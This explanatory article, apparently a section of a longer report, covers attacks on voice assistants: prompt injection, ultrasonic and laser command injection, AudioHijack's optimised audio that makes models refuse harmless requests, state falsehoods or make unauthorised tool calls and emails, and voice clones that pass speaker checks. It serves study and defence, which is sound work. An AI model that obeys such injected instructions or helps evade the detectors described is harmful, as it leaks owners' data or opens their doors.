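# Voice assistants with several AI models and connected apps: how they are attacked and defended

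## How a spoken request travels through an assistant

A voice assistant is a product that takes spoken requests, answers in speech and can act through apps or devices. For years these products mostly set timers, played music and reported the weather. They now handle much more of their owners' personal information and everyday tasks. Apple (2026) announced a version of Siri that searches the web and a user's messages, mail and photos, reads what is on the screen and acts across apps, using some models on the device and others on Apple's servers. A large language model interprets the request. This is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before. A multi-model assistant can send a request to more than one such model, often from different companies. The model that receives the request may then use connected apps,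 which are apps and services whose content the assistant can read or whose functions it can use.

All of this widens the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out of it. The easiest way to see where those points lie is to follow a single request, using an invented household assistant as the example throughout. The assistant uses three models. The first takes in the owner's speech and handles simple requests alone, the second is a larger model from the same company, and the third is another large model from a competitor. All three can use the connected apps. The assistant reads messages, mail, calendar entries, web pages and shared audio such as voice notes. All five are untrusted content, meaning that someone other than the user could have written or altered them. The assistant can also perform twelve actions, including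 unlocking the front door. Its owner, busy in the kitchen, asks it to read out the plumber's latest message and let him in if he has arrived.

### From the microphone to the model

The device first has to detect that somebody is talking to it. Apple's published design for Siri does this in stages, all on the device. A small detector on a low-power processor listens continuously and compares the sound with the phonemes of "Siri" and "Hey Siri", and the device discards anything that doesn't resemble them. A larger model then checks the sounds that remain. On a personal device such as a phone, another component compares the voice with a statistical profile built from five phrases that the owner spoke during set-up. Once full speech recognition has started, a last check uses the whole utterance to estimate whether the speaker was addressing the device. One version of this check uses the recogniser's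 uncertainty, because a real request usually produces fewer competing transcriptions than background noise does.

Apple presents the voice comparison as a way to prevent false activations, such as when a visitor says "Hey Siri" or someone says "cereal", and such a filter is weaker protection than a lock. Owners can also start the new Siri without the wake word, using a button or a swipe, and Siri answers on the lock screen. Apple's June 2026 developer talk *Secure your app* warns that someone holding a locked phone could therefore use an app through Siri, unless the app's developer has required the phone to be unlocked for that action.

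Designs differ in how the sound then reaches a language model. The older design is a chain in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, the language model works on the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads out the answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still recommends the chain to anyone who wants to inspect or change the text between stages. A developer can store the transcript, run a policy check on it before the model responds, and hold back the speech until the software has reached an approved answer. The model receives the same transcript that the developer checks. However, the chain adds delay and loses whatever a voice conveys beyond its words.

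An audio-language model takes sound as input without first transcribing it. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine sound and text in one input. Some models match short stretches of sound to entries in a fixed codebook, which turns speech into a series of audio tokens that are part of the model's vocabulary, along with the tokens for words. Others use a small adapter network to convert acoustic features into the same kind of numerical vectors that the model uses for text, and a few models do both.

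Developers can still get a transcript from such a system, but the model never used it. In OpenAI's realtime service, a separate speech recogniser produces the transcript from the same recording, and the transcript may arrive before or after the model's response. OpenAI tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide". In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript read "otoo accident", but the voice model correctly recognised that the caller had been in an auto accident.

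That slip is harmless, and the model was the one that got it right, but the same gap between transcript and model is a problem for security. A filter that checks the transcript for suspicious words searches text that the model did not read, and it may finish after the model has acted. OpenAI's remedy is to ask the voice model for a transcript in a second request. In OpenAI's examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as the separate recogniser when the request includes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it includes the whole session. The second request should reduce mismatches, but it runs the model again under different instructions, so it cannot prove how the model interpreted the audio the first time.

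OpenAI also offers a mixed design, in which a voice model holds the conversation and passes reasoning and tool use to a separate model. A developer who runs that second model must build its requests from transcripts. This again gives the developer a text to inspect before the assistant acts, but OpenAI warns that the transcripts may contain mistakes, so the text may not match what the owner said.

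### Reading, acting and answering

The router, the component that decides which model handles a request, now sends the plumber request to one of the two larger models. Passing a request and some of its context from one model to another is called a hand-off. In OpenAI's mixed design, the model behind the voice can come from any provider, so the owner may hear one company's voice while another company's model handles the request.

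The chosen model has to turn the request into steps. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini assistants did this at the time of the study. A central model planned a series of tasks and carried them out through specialised agents for mail, calendar, files or home devices, each with its own tools. The assistant also had one memory for the current conversation and another that lasted between conversations. The second contained facts the user had saved and information from their files, mail and meetings.

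In the plumber example, the plan is short: fetch his latest message, work out whether he is at the door, and open the lock if he is. The model cannot do any of this by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request for software to carry out an action, which names the tool and gives the details to use. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces either another tool call or an answer for the user. Apple and others call this cycle the agentic loop. After the first cycle, the plumber's message is part of the input the model uses to choose its next action, which may be to open the lock.

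Software can check the tool call before it reaches the lock. Apple's system rates an action's risk from a fixed rating for that type of action and the current state of the device, and it asks the user to confirm when the risk is high. OpenAI leaves permissions and confirmations to the developer's application. Both put the check outside the model, which is the right place for it because a model that goes wrong cannot skip it.

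The spoken reply comes last. In OpenAI's mixed design, the owner hears a paraphrase because the company trained its voice model to put results into its own words. OpenAI also cautions that interrupting the conversation doesn't stop the work running in the background. If an owner shouts "stop", the assistant may go quiet but the door may still open, unless the developer has built in a way to cancel. The company advises developers to test whether spoken confirmations match completed actions. On a speaker without a screen, the confirmation may be the owner's only record of what happened.

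### Why outside text can act as an instruction

When the model decides about the door, its input holds the maker's instructions, the owner's request and the plumber's message. A person would see that these come from three sources with very different authority. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that for a model everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this mixing of trusted and untrusted content.

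He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, the visitor can type a fragment of a command and get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no such repair. He reasons that a database engine treats commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote it. He prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using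 them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually correct an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and limit its harm.

Willison bases his argument on how the models work, and says only that there is a "good chance" that no complete fix will come. Developers can partly protect a model by training it to rank the user's instructions above anything that looks like an instruction in a document, or by putting markers around outside text to show that it is untrusted. Apple recommends the markers but classes them as probabilistic, because an attacker can write text that cancels their effect. Willison doubts that the failure rate can become low enough to accept, because attackers can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. He calls a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

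Sound makes the separation harder. In a typed chat, the developer knows which characters came from the keyboard and which from an email, but a microphone picks up the owner, the television and a visitor in one recording. Chen and colleagues note that audio can serve as both data and instruction, as when someone plays a clip and asks a question about it aloud.

Researchers divide prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls the whole input and is normally the user. In indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in untrusted content, and a model follows them as if the user had given them. Auditory prompt injection is indirect prompt injection carried by sound instead of text. A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets a model to produce something its safeguards should block. Safeguards are the training, filters and checks meant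 to stop a model from giving harmful answers or taking harmful actions. Chen and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a typical form of direct prompt injection. Willison treats them as separate from prompt injection, and worries that developers who confuse the two will think the problem is a chatbot embarrassing its maker and ignore it.

Safeguards against jailbreaks are poorly suited to injected instructions because they look for requests that are harmful whoever makes them, such as a request for a weapon recipe. Forwarding an email or opening a door is a normal task for an assistant, and the harm arises because the owner did not ask for it. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's response to an injected instruction can comply with every safety policy and still do damage.

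Apple distinguishes two ways this happens. In data poisoning, the assistant performs the action the user wanted, but the attacker has changed the details, so a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant opens a web page whose address contains the email's text, which sends that text to whoever runs the page. A confirmation that names only the type of action would do little against data poisoning, since the user did mean to send a message.

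### Who can attack, and from where

Users can attack their own assistant. They control the wording and attachments of every request and can try as often as they like. They mostly want a jailbreak, which can harm the model's provider or third parties. Nassi and colleagues also mention a commercial variant, in which a customer talks a company's chatbot into a discount. In a shared home, it is less clear who counts as the user, because the device may accept requests from several people.

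An attacker who can make or alter sound may never touch the assistant. They can speak near the microphone, play something through a loudspeaker, imitate the owner's voice, or doctor a recording that the owner will later ask about. Chen and colleagues study doctored audio and assume an attacker who can neither hear nor influence what the user asks. The doctored audio therefore has to work whatever the question is, and it has to sound normal because the user is listening too. But they also assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and internal parameters, because many companies publish their audio models or close relatives of them. This reasoning is fair for those companies, but weaker for an assistant whose maker has released neither. Doctored audio can reach an assistant in ordinary ways: through a video or song from the internet, an online meeting in which every participant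 contributes audio, or media that the assistant fetches on its own from messages and web pages.

Someone who can send content to the user needs much less. Nassi and colleagues assume an attacker who sends an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document and waits for the user to ask what is new. The attacker has to know the victim's email address, but needs no special hardware or knowledge of the model's internals. The plumber is in this position, and so is anyone else who has the owner's number.

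The maker of a connected app writes the name and description that the model uses to work out what a tool is for, and receives the details that the model sends when it calls the tool. The app's answer then goes straight into the model's input. Even an honest maker can add to the danger. Willison criticizes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. One tool might read private files, another fetch web pages and a third send data out. Each may be sound, but no vendor has examined the combination.

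An attacker can hold more than one of these positions. For example, someone who sends the owner a doctored voice note controls both a sound and a message.

### Three conditions for danger

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when an injected instruction can do serious harm. The three conditions are that the assistant has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. When all three hold, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the assistant collect private data and send it out. The theft fails if any condition is missing. Email access alone can meet all three, since a mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send from it.

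Apple widens the third condition to actions with any side effect. This version is better for a household assistant because Willison wrote his test with stolen data in mind. His test would not flag an attack that only unlocked the front door, since a lock sends no data to anyone. Apple's version also covers actions that look harmless, such as setting a kitchen timer with a label. An injected instruction can set the timer and choose the label. When the user later asks which timers are running, the attacker's text enters a new conversation.

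The twelve actions of the example assistant sort as follows.

| What an attacker could gain | Actions |
|---|---|
| Information leaves the house | Send a message; send an email; place a call; share a photo; open a web page |
| The owner loses money | Order from a shop |
| The owner loses data | Delete a photo; delete a calendar entry |
| Something physical changes | Adjust the heating; open the front-door lock |
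| Planted text returns later | Create a calendar entry; set a labelled timer |

Willison's wording clearly covers the first row, and Apple's covers the whole table. But if every action meets the third condition, Apple's wider test no longer separates a dangerous assistant from a safe one, and designers have to grade the actions by how much harm each can do, as Apple does. Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely, which is sound for someone choosing tools for a narrow job but hard to follow for a product sold on its ability to read the owner's mail and act on it.

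Avoiding the combination within a single request is more realistic. If the owner asks only for a timer, the model doesn't need to read any messages. The plumber request needs the whole combination, because a private message written by an outsider decides whether a door opens. The example assistant has five sources of untrusted content and twelve actions, which makes sixty pairings of a source with an action, or 180 if it matters which of the three models reads the content. These totals count possible routes for an attack without weighting them by likelihood or harm, so a web page that sets a stray timer counts as much as a text message that unlocks the house.

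## Commands hidden in sound

Four of the example assistant's five sources of untrusted content are mostly text, which the owner could in principle read over. The fifth is shared audio, which the owner can only listen to. Attackers can also send commands through the microphone. Researchers were exploiting the difference between what people hear and what a device registers years before assistants contained large language models, and some of the newest attacks reuse that work.

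### A short history

Human hearing stops at about 20 kHz, but microphones respond to higher frequencies. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) used this to send commands that nobody in the room could hear. The attack used a spoken command to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, much as an AM radio station varies its carrier wave. Microphones distort sound slightly, and this distortion recreates the original speech as an electrical signal inside the device. The attack worked on Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana and the assistants of Samsung and Huawei.

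The method needed a powerful transmitter and reached about 175 cm at most, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). NUIT, a later attack developed by researchers at the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), needs no special transmitter because it uses frequencies near the limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can produce. According to UTSA, an attacker could put the signal in an online video. When the victim plays the video, the signal can reach the microphone of the same device, or it can travel from a laptop or car audio system to the microphone of another device.

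An attacker with a laser and a clear line of sight to the microphone can send commands from much further away. *Light Commands* (2020) describes how a microphone converts light of varying brightness into an electrical signal, as if the light were sound. The researchers injected commands from more than 100 metres away, through clear glass windows, into devices using Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal. Weak security in these systems then exposed connected locks and cars.

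In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) made an Amazon Echo obey commands played through its own loudspeaker. They only needed a way to make it play an audio file, and did not have to be close to it or aim a beam at it. A second flaw, which they named Full Volume, roughly doubled the rate at which the Echo recognised these commands. When they combined the two flaws, the Echo executed commands correctly 99% of the time. They could control household appliances, buy things, tamper with linked calendars and eavesdrop on the owner.

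Flaws in the microphone are the hardest to fix, because a manufacturer can update a device's software after selling it but not its hardware. Software can still look for signs of an attack. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), another survey, describes a research defence called EarArray, which uses the fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. It detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy. Some devices are still vulnerable to ultrasonic attacks, though. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used one against a commercial smartphone with a built-in AI agent, and it worked in about 60% of trials.

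In all of these attacks the device receives an ordinary spoken command, so any transcripts the developer keeps would contain the attacker's words, even if the owner heard nothing.

### Altering a recording

Auditory prompt injection can work without a spoken command. In AudioHijack, a method developed by Chen and colleagues, the attacker first alters a recording. A user then gives the recording to an assistant and asks it to perform a task, such as transcribing a meeting or naming a piece of music.

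The formal goal has two parts. Let *x* be the original recording, *x′* the altered one, *c* whatever the user says or types, and *M* the model. The attacker picks a misbehaviour *B* and looks for an *x′* such that

Behaviour(*M*(*x′*, *c*)) = *B*, while Similarity(*x′*, *x*) > *δ*

The first condition must hold whatever *c* is. The second requires the altered recording to have a similarity of at least *δ* to the original, so that a listener has no reason for suspicion. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet, because a larger change to the sound gives more control over the model but is easier to hear.

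In AudioHijack, the attacker chooses a response, which can be a tool call, and then searches for small changes to a recording that make the model likely to give that response. Mixing a spoken instruction into the recording would be simpler, but people would hear it, and some audio-language models do not follow spoken instructions. Because AudioHijack adds no hidden voice, a separate speech recogniser would probably transcribe only the original speech, and a filter that searched the transcript would find nothing wrong.

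The search uses a standard technique. For each number in the digital recording, the attacker calculates how much a small change would raise or lower the probability of the chosen response. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. The attacker adjusts every number slightly in the direction that makes the response more likely, recalculates, and repeats the process thousands of times. Calculating the gradient requires the model's internal parameters, or weights.

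Audio tokens interfere with this calculation. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the output stays constant until a larger change makes it jump. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search. Chen and colleagues run the model with its real, all-or-nothing choices but calculate the slopes as if it had used a weighted blend of codebook entries, which changes smoothly with the sound. The resulting slopes are only estimates, but they were good enough to guide the search on most models.

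The second difficulty was that the user's request was unknown. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that earlier token contributes to the new one. Chen and colleagues noticed that in their failed attacks, the user's request received most of the attention and the recording received little. They therefore prepared each recording against 100 different requests at once and added a penalty whenever the recording's share of attention fell below a set level.

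They tested both measures on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings prepared against a single request produced the misbehaviour in 18% to 65% of tests with new requests, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Recordings prepared against many requests did so in more than 77% of tests. The attention penalty added another 1 to 14 percentage points, so most of the improvement seems to come from the variety of requests. Even with only 20 requests, the success rate stayed above 64%.

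The last problem was hiding the changes to the recording. Most earlier methods add a faint noise, which can sound like electronic hiss. AudioHijack filters the recording so that the changes resemble room echoes. The altered speech scored 3.16 on a standard computed estimate of speech quality, which runs to about 4.5, while the better of two noise-adding methods scored 2.23.

These scores leave out the echo itself, because Chen and colleagues compared each altered recording with an echoing version of the original. They ran no listening tests, so their claim that users cannot perceive the attack rests on computed measures and on samples they put online. The whole attack lies within sound that the user can hear, so the many press reports that call it "inaudible" are wrong. Someone who had never heard the original, though, might well take the altered version for a recording made in a bare room.

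### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested 13 audio-language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear the audio, refusing harmless requests, stating falsehoods, passing on phishing links, adopting a different persona, and misusing tools. For the first five, they ran 13,000 trials with requests that had not been used to prepare the recordings. Three other language models judged whether each response showed the intended misbehaviour. The average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

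Only three of the thirteen models could use tools. They had four: searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the tool, wrote the call in valid form and filled in the attacker's details correctly. Unauthorised web searches succeeded in up to 96% of attempts on average. A two-step attack, in which the model listed the owner's appointments and then emailed them out, succeeded in 79%. The widely quoted range of 79% to 96% matches these averages, which cover only the three models that could use tools.

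SpeechGPT, one of the older designs, resisted much better than the rest, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. Its codebook has only 1,000 audio tokens, while two comparable models use more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the small vocabulary gives the attack's search too few options. A coarse codebook offers some protection, but it presumably also discards detail that a voice assistant needs.

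Voxtral-Mini's resistance was more useful. In the two-step attack, it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, and the attack's success rate fell to 59%. But the attack still succeeded in most attempts, and the attacker was manipulating the same model that decided whether to ask.

The attack can also work in long recordings. In one test, Chen and colleagues altered only 15 seconds of each clip. The attack succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%. These figures may overstate how well the attack works, because the test used the smallest model and an easy target, which was to make the model respond that it heard nothing. Preparing the 15-second alteration took 32 to 107 minutes on two graphics processors, a modest amount of computing for a recording that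 can reach many people.

### Attacks on commercial agents

Chen and colleagues then tested three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral. They prepared recordings using public models running on their own machines, kept 50 successful trials for each misbehaviour, and sent those recordings to the commercial agents over the internet. The table shows the share that also worked on the commercial agents.

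| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be unable to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Makes an unauthorised tool call | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Because every recording had already worked once, these figures measure how well a successful attack carries over, and a fresh attack would do somewhat worse. The first two columns are also easier cases for the attacker, since each company had published a model closely related to the one it sells. Voxtral Small is a harder test because it shares the part that processes sound with the public model but has a different and much larger language model. Four in ten unauthorised tool calls still went through.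 Phishing links mostly failed, probably because the model has to reproduce a link exactly for it to work.

The researchers supplied the tools themselves, using the same definitions as in their local tests. They showed that the agents would run searches, download files and email data for an attacker. They describe what they tested as "several simple voice agents", and they did not break into a finished product connected to a real mailbox.

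Microsoft made much the same point in reply. In a statement printed in Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos Can Hijack Your AI Voice Chatbot*, the company thanked the researchers, said they had tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions", and added that developers can build protection into their own applications. Microsoft described the study fairly, but it left the problem to developers and announced no change to the model. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* reports that the researchers told Microsoft and Mistral before publishing and that Mistral did not respond to a request for comment.

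### Defences that failed, and one that partly worked

No defence existed for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from other settings. The simplest was a warning in the model's instructions, with examples of normal and manipulated conversations. The warning lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour.

They also asked the model to compare its own response with the user's request and report any mismatch. The model caught 28% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of harmless recordings. It missed nearly all the attacks that had made it refuse to help or say it heard nothing, because those responses look like ordinary failures.

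Other defences inspect the recording for tampering. One detector hides some of the recording's audio tokens, which should change the model's predictions more if the audio has been altered, because altered audio tends to be brittle. With its threshold set so that both error rates were equal, it missed between 21% and 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of harmless recordings. WaveGuard, designed for speech recognisers, distorts the recording slightly and checks whether the result changes. It did little better than guessing.

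The best detector looked for the unusual attention that the model gives to the altered recording, which is what makes the attack succeed. Its alarms were correct 98% of the time, and it caught 93% of the attacks. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows about the detector and alters the recording so that it draws less attention. The detector caught only 69% of these attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Such a detector also needs the model's attention weights, which a company that runs the model can read but a developer who rents it over the internet usually cannot.

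All of these defences are meant to detect the attack in the recording, in the response or inside the model. Chen and colleagues did not test a check based only on the requested action, such as the confirmation that Apple's system requires for risky actions.

### From a file to a room

Press reports describe situations that Chen and colleagues did not test. Futurism begins with a background video that takes over a smart speaker, and ChannelNews' *Hidden Audio Attacks Could Turn AI Assistants Into Security Risks* mentions hidden cues in "background sound". Chen and colleagues fed every recording to the models as a digital file and left phones and smart speakers to future work. The ChannelNews article also misreports the upper success rate as 90%.

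When a sound is played aloud, the loudspeaker alters its tone, the room adds echoes, other noises mix in, and the microphone distorts the result. An attack that depends on carefully shaped artificial echoes may become much less effective when real ones are added. It would also have to reach an assistant that was already listening, or get past the wake-word checks first.

Related work makes it unwise to rule the possibility out. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), researchers played altered audio through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open model. With the better preparation methods, their jailbreaks succeeded at least 70% of the time. Altered audio can therefore still work after being played through the air. But the phone only recorded the sound, and the experiment didn't include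 a live assistant with a wake word or a voice check. It also used a different method from AudioHijack, so it doesn't show how often AudioHijack would succeed in a living room.

For now, the well-supported danger is a command hidden in an audio file. If the plumber sends a voice note instead of a text message, the assistant receives the recording exactly as he made it, because the sound doesn't have to pass through a loudspeaker and a room.

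### What secrecy protects

AudioHijack needs the weights of the target or of a closely related model. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), a study of jailbreaks delivered by near-ultrasound, calls full access to the model an unrealistic assumption, because most companies offer their audio models only as online services. The AudioHijack results show that Microsoft and Mistral give attackers enough access by publishing a closely related model. Google's case is less clear, since it publishes Gemma-3n, which AudioHijack defeated, but keeps its Gemini models closed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a recording made for Gemma-3n works on Gemini, and they acknowledge that transfer between model families is weak.

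A company that publishes neither its model nor a related one therefore gets some protection from finely altered recordings. This protection depends on keeping the weights secret, and attackers would not need the weights if they had a method that learned from the model's answers alone. Chen and colleagues name such a method as a direction for future research.

Keeping a model's weights and internal instructions secret does not stop an attacker who speaks to it in a way that the owner overlooks. Liu and colleagues tested such an attack without access to either. Their attacker plays a spoken command while the owner is talking, phrased to resemble an update to the task. The owner has already opened the conversation, so the command does not have to pass a wake-word check. They disguised the command in ten ways, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion, unusual speed, dialect and a foreign language.

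Liu and colleagues tested the disguised commands on 11 models. They digitally mixed the owner's speech with the attacker's and recorded which tools each model called in a simulated environment. Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected command in 69% of cases and the audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 50%. The average across all the models was 49%. Commands disguised as ultrasound succeeded in 82% of cases and those in a foreign language in 72%, but whispered commands succeeded in only 6%. Another language model helped to judge the results, and Liu and colleagues warn that a simulated tool call does not prove that a real product would carry out the action.

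More capable models were not safer. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of normal requests without an attack, the highest rate among the Gemini models, but it was also the easiest of all the models to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27%, but it completed only 42% of normal requests, so much of its apparent resistance may be failure to follow speech.

The owner may notice the attack because it tends to interfere with their requests. Gemini 3 Pro completed the owner's request only 41% of the time under attack. Someone who asks about the weather and gets no sensible answer may suspect an attack, but they could just as easily assume the assistant made a mistake.

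In physical tests at half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the attacker's loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. Liu and colleagues also tried the foreign-language version on three more models from 2 to 5 metres away. It worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance, but 12 combinations are too few to establish a success rate.

Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory then spoke to the commercial smartphone without knowing when an attack would come. They rarely noticed the ultrasound, which needed a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, but they often noticed the distorted sounds. Speech in a dialect or foreign language caught their attention, but they usually did not understand the command. Attacks using such speech need no special equipment, and people may ignore a few foreign words in a home with a television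 on.

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that separates the mixed sound into two tracks and checks whether different people are speaking. It blocks the input if the second voice is loud enough to matter and says something meaningful. On average across the models, it reduced the success rate of the ultrasonic attack from 82% to 34% and of the foreign-language attack from 72% to 29%. It wrongly blocked no more than 1.5% of harmless requests in recordings with street, station, bus or park noise, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking.

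A busy family kitchen probably sounds more like the meeting room than the park. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask for confirmation when it detects a second speaker, but they acknowledge that frequent questions would be a burden. The defence also relies on the attacker sounding different from the owner, so it is less reliable when the attacker replays the owner's voice or uses a good clone of it.

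## How attackers use AI: cloned voices and optimised instructions

AI has made it cheap to clone the voice of an assistant's owner. Attackers can also have a computer search for inputs that make a model misbehave. AudioHijack did this with sound, and the same approach works with text. Criminals already use cloned voices, though mainly against people and businesses rather than voice assistants. The evidence on text optimised this way comes from laboratories, including a study of Apple's on-device model by RSAC, the company behind the RSA Conference on computer security.

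### How an assistant recognises a speaker

The voice profile that an owner creates during set-up is a list of numbers that describes how they sound, whatever they say. The software converts each new request into a similar list and compares the two. According to Google, a Google Assistant device stores the profile and sends it to Google's servers when someone speaks, and Google deletes it after the comparison.

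A common way to compare the lists is cosine similarity. If *e* is the stored profile and *v* is the list for the new request, the score is

*s* = (*e* · *v*) / (|*e*| |*v*|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) explains that the software accepts the speaker if *s* reaches a threshold *τ*, which the system sets in advance. Scores from different recognisers are not comparable. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of tools meant to protect people's voices from cloning, used one recogniser with a threshold of 0.25 and another with a threshold of 0.697. A score of 0.5 would pass the first and fail the second.

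The owner's score varies with a cold, a noisy room or the distance to the microphone, and some strangers happen to sound like the owner. Any threshold therefore produces two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors the software accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts it rejects. A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Researchers often summarise a recogniser's accuracy by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. The recognisers in *De-AntiFake* had equal error rates of 1.6% and 1.8% on the researchers' own data.

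A bank can set a strict threshold because customers who fail the check can prove their identity in another way. The maker of a kitchen speaker has a reason to be more lenient, since owners will probably switch the feature off if it keeps rejecting them.

A shared speaker gives a stranger more voice profiles to match. Up to six people can register their voices on a HomePod, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, and Google has the same limit. If a stranger has a 1% chance of matching any one profile, and these chances are independent, the chance of matching at least one of six is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%.

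Accidental matches are more likely in large collections of voice profiles. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) compared 60 artificial voices, modelled on no real person, with the profiles of roughly 1,100 voice actors. At the equal-error threshold, 11.7% of the artificial voices matched an actor on one recogniser and 16.7% on another. All 60 voices came from one generator, so the rates may not hold for others. A home with six profiles should see far fewer accidental matches.

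### What a cloned voice does to the trade-off

Developers usually measure false acceptance by testing with strangers who speak in their own voices. A cloned voice scores much closer to the owner's voice than most strangers' voices do, so a threshold that rejects nearly all strangers may still accept many clones.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how many cloned voices a speaker recogniser would accept. They trained three open-source cloning systems on 50 Mandarin speakers, using 20 minutes of speech from each. They set the recogniser's threshold so that it would accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000.

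| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |

The recogniser accepted clones thousands of times as often as it accepted ordinary impostors. Raising the threshold further, to a level that would stop the average Bert-VITS2 clone, would also reject many of the owner's requests, because that clone scores between 0.6 and 0.8, the typical range for two genuine recordings of the same person.

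Hong and colleagues say that clones made from "very small samples" can bypass "commercial" systems, which is more than their experiment showed. They built the recogniser themselves from a published design, and twenty minutes of speech is a fair amount, although anyone who appears on a podcast may have published that much. They say half a minute to two minutes of speech is enough for GPT-SoVITS, but they did not test whether clones made from so little would get past the recogniser.

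An older experiment shows that choosing a new threshold does not restore accuracy. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) reviews a test by Partila and colleagues in which a recogniser's equal error rate rose from 6.1% against human impostors to 32.6% against synthetic speech from Tacotron 2, an earlier speech generator. Even at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the recogniser would accept about a third of the fakes and reject about a third of the genuine attempts.

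A company can add a separate detector that looks for signs of artificial speech. Hong and colleagues trained one that had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the cloning systems used in its training. The rate was 24.84% on a small set of 326 recordings whose fakes came from eight other generators. Background noise also raised the error rate, to 16.24%, but training the detector on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%. Noise is easier to prepare for than new generators, because attackers can use a new generator before developers have had a chance to train the detector on it.

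Banks have the same problem on phone calls. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that noise and audio compression often reduce detectors' performance, and that banks are looking at ways to assess the voice together with the customer's behaviour and transaction details.

### Whether people can hear the difference

A family member who overhears a strange request might step in, and on many business calls an employee decides whether to trust the caller. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people detect cloned voices. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers from short recordings using ElevenLabs, a commercial service.

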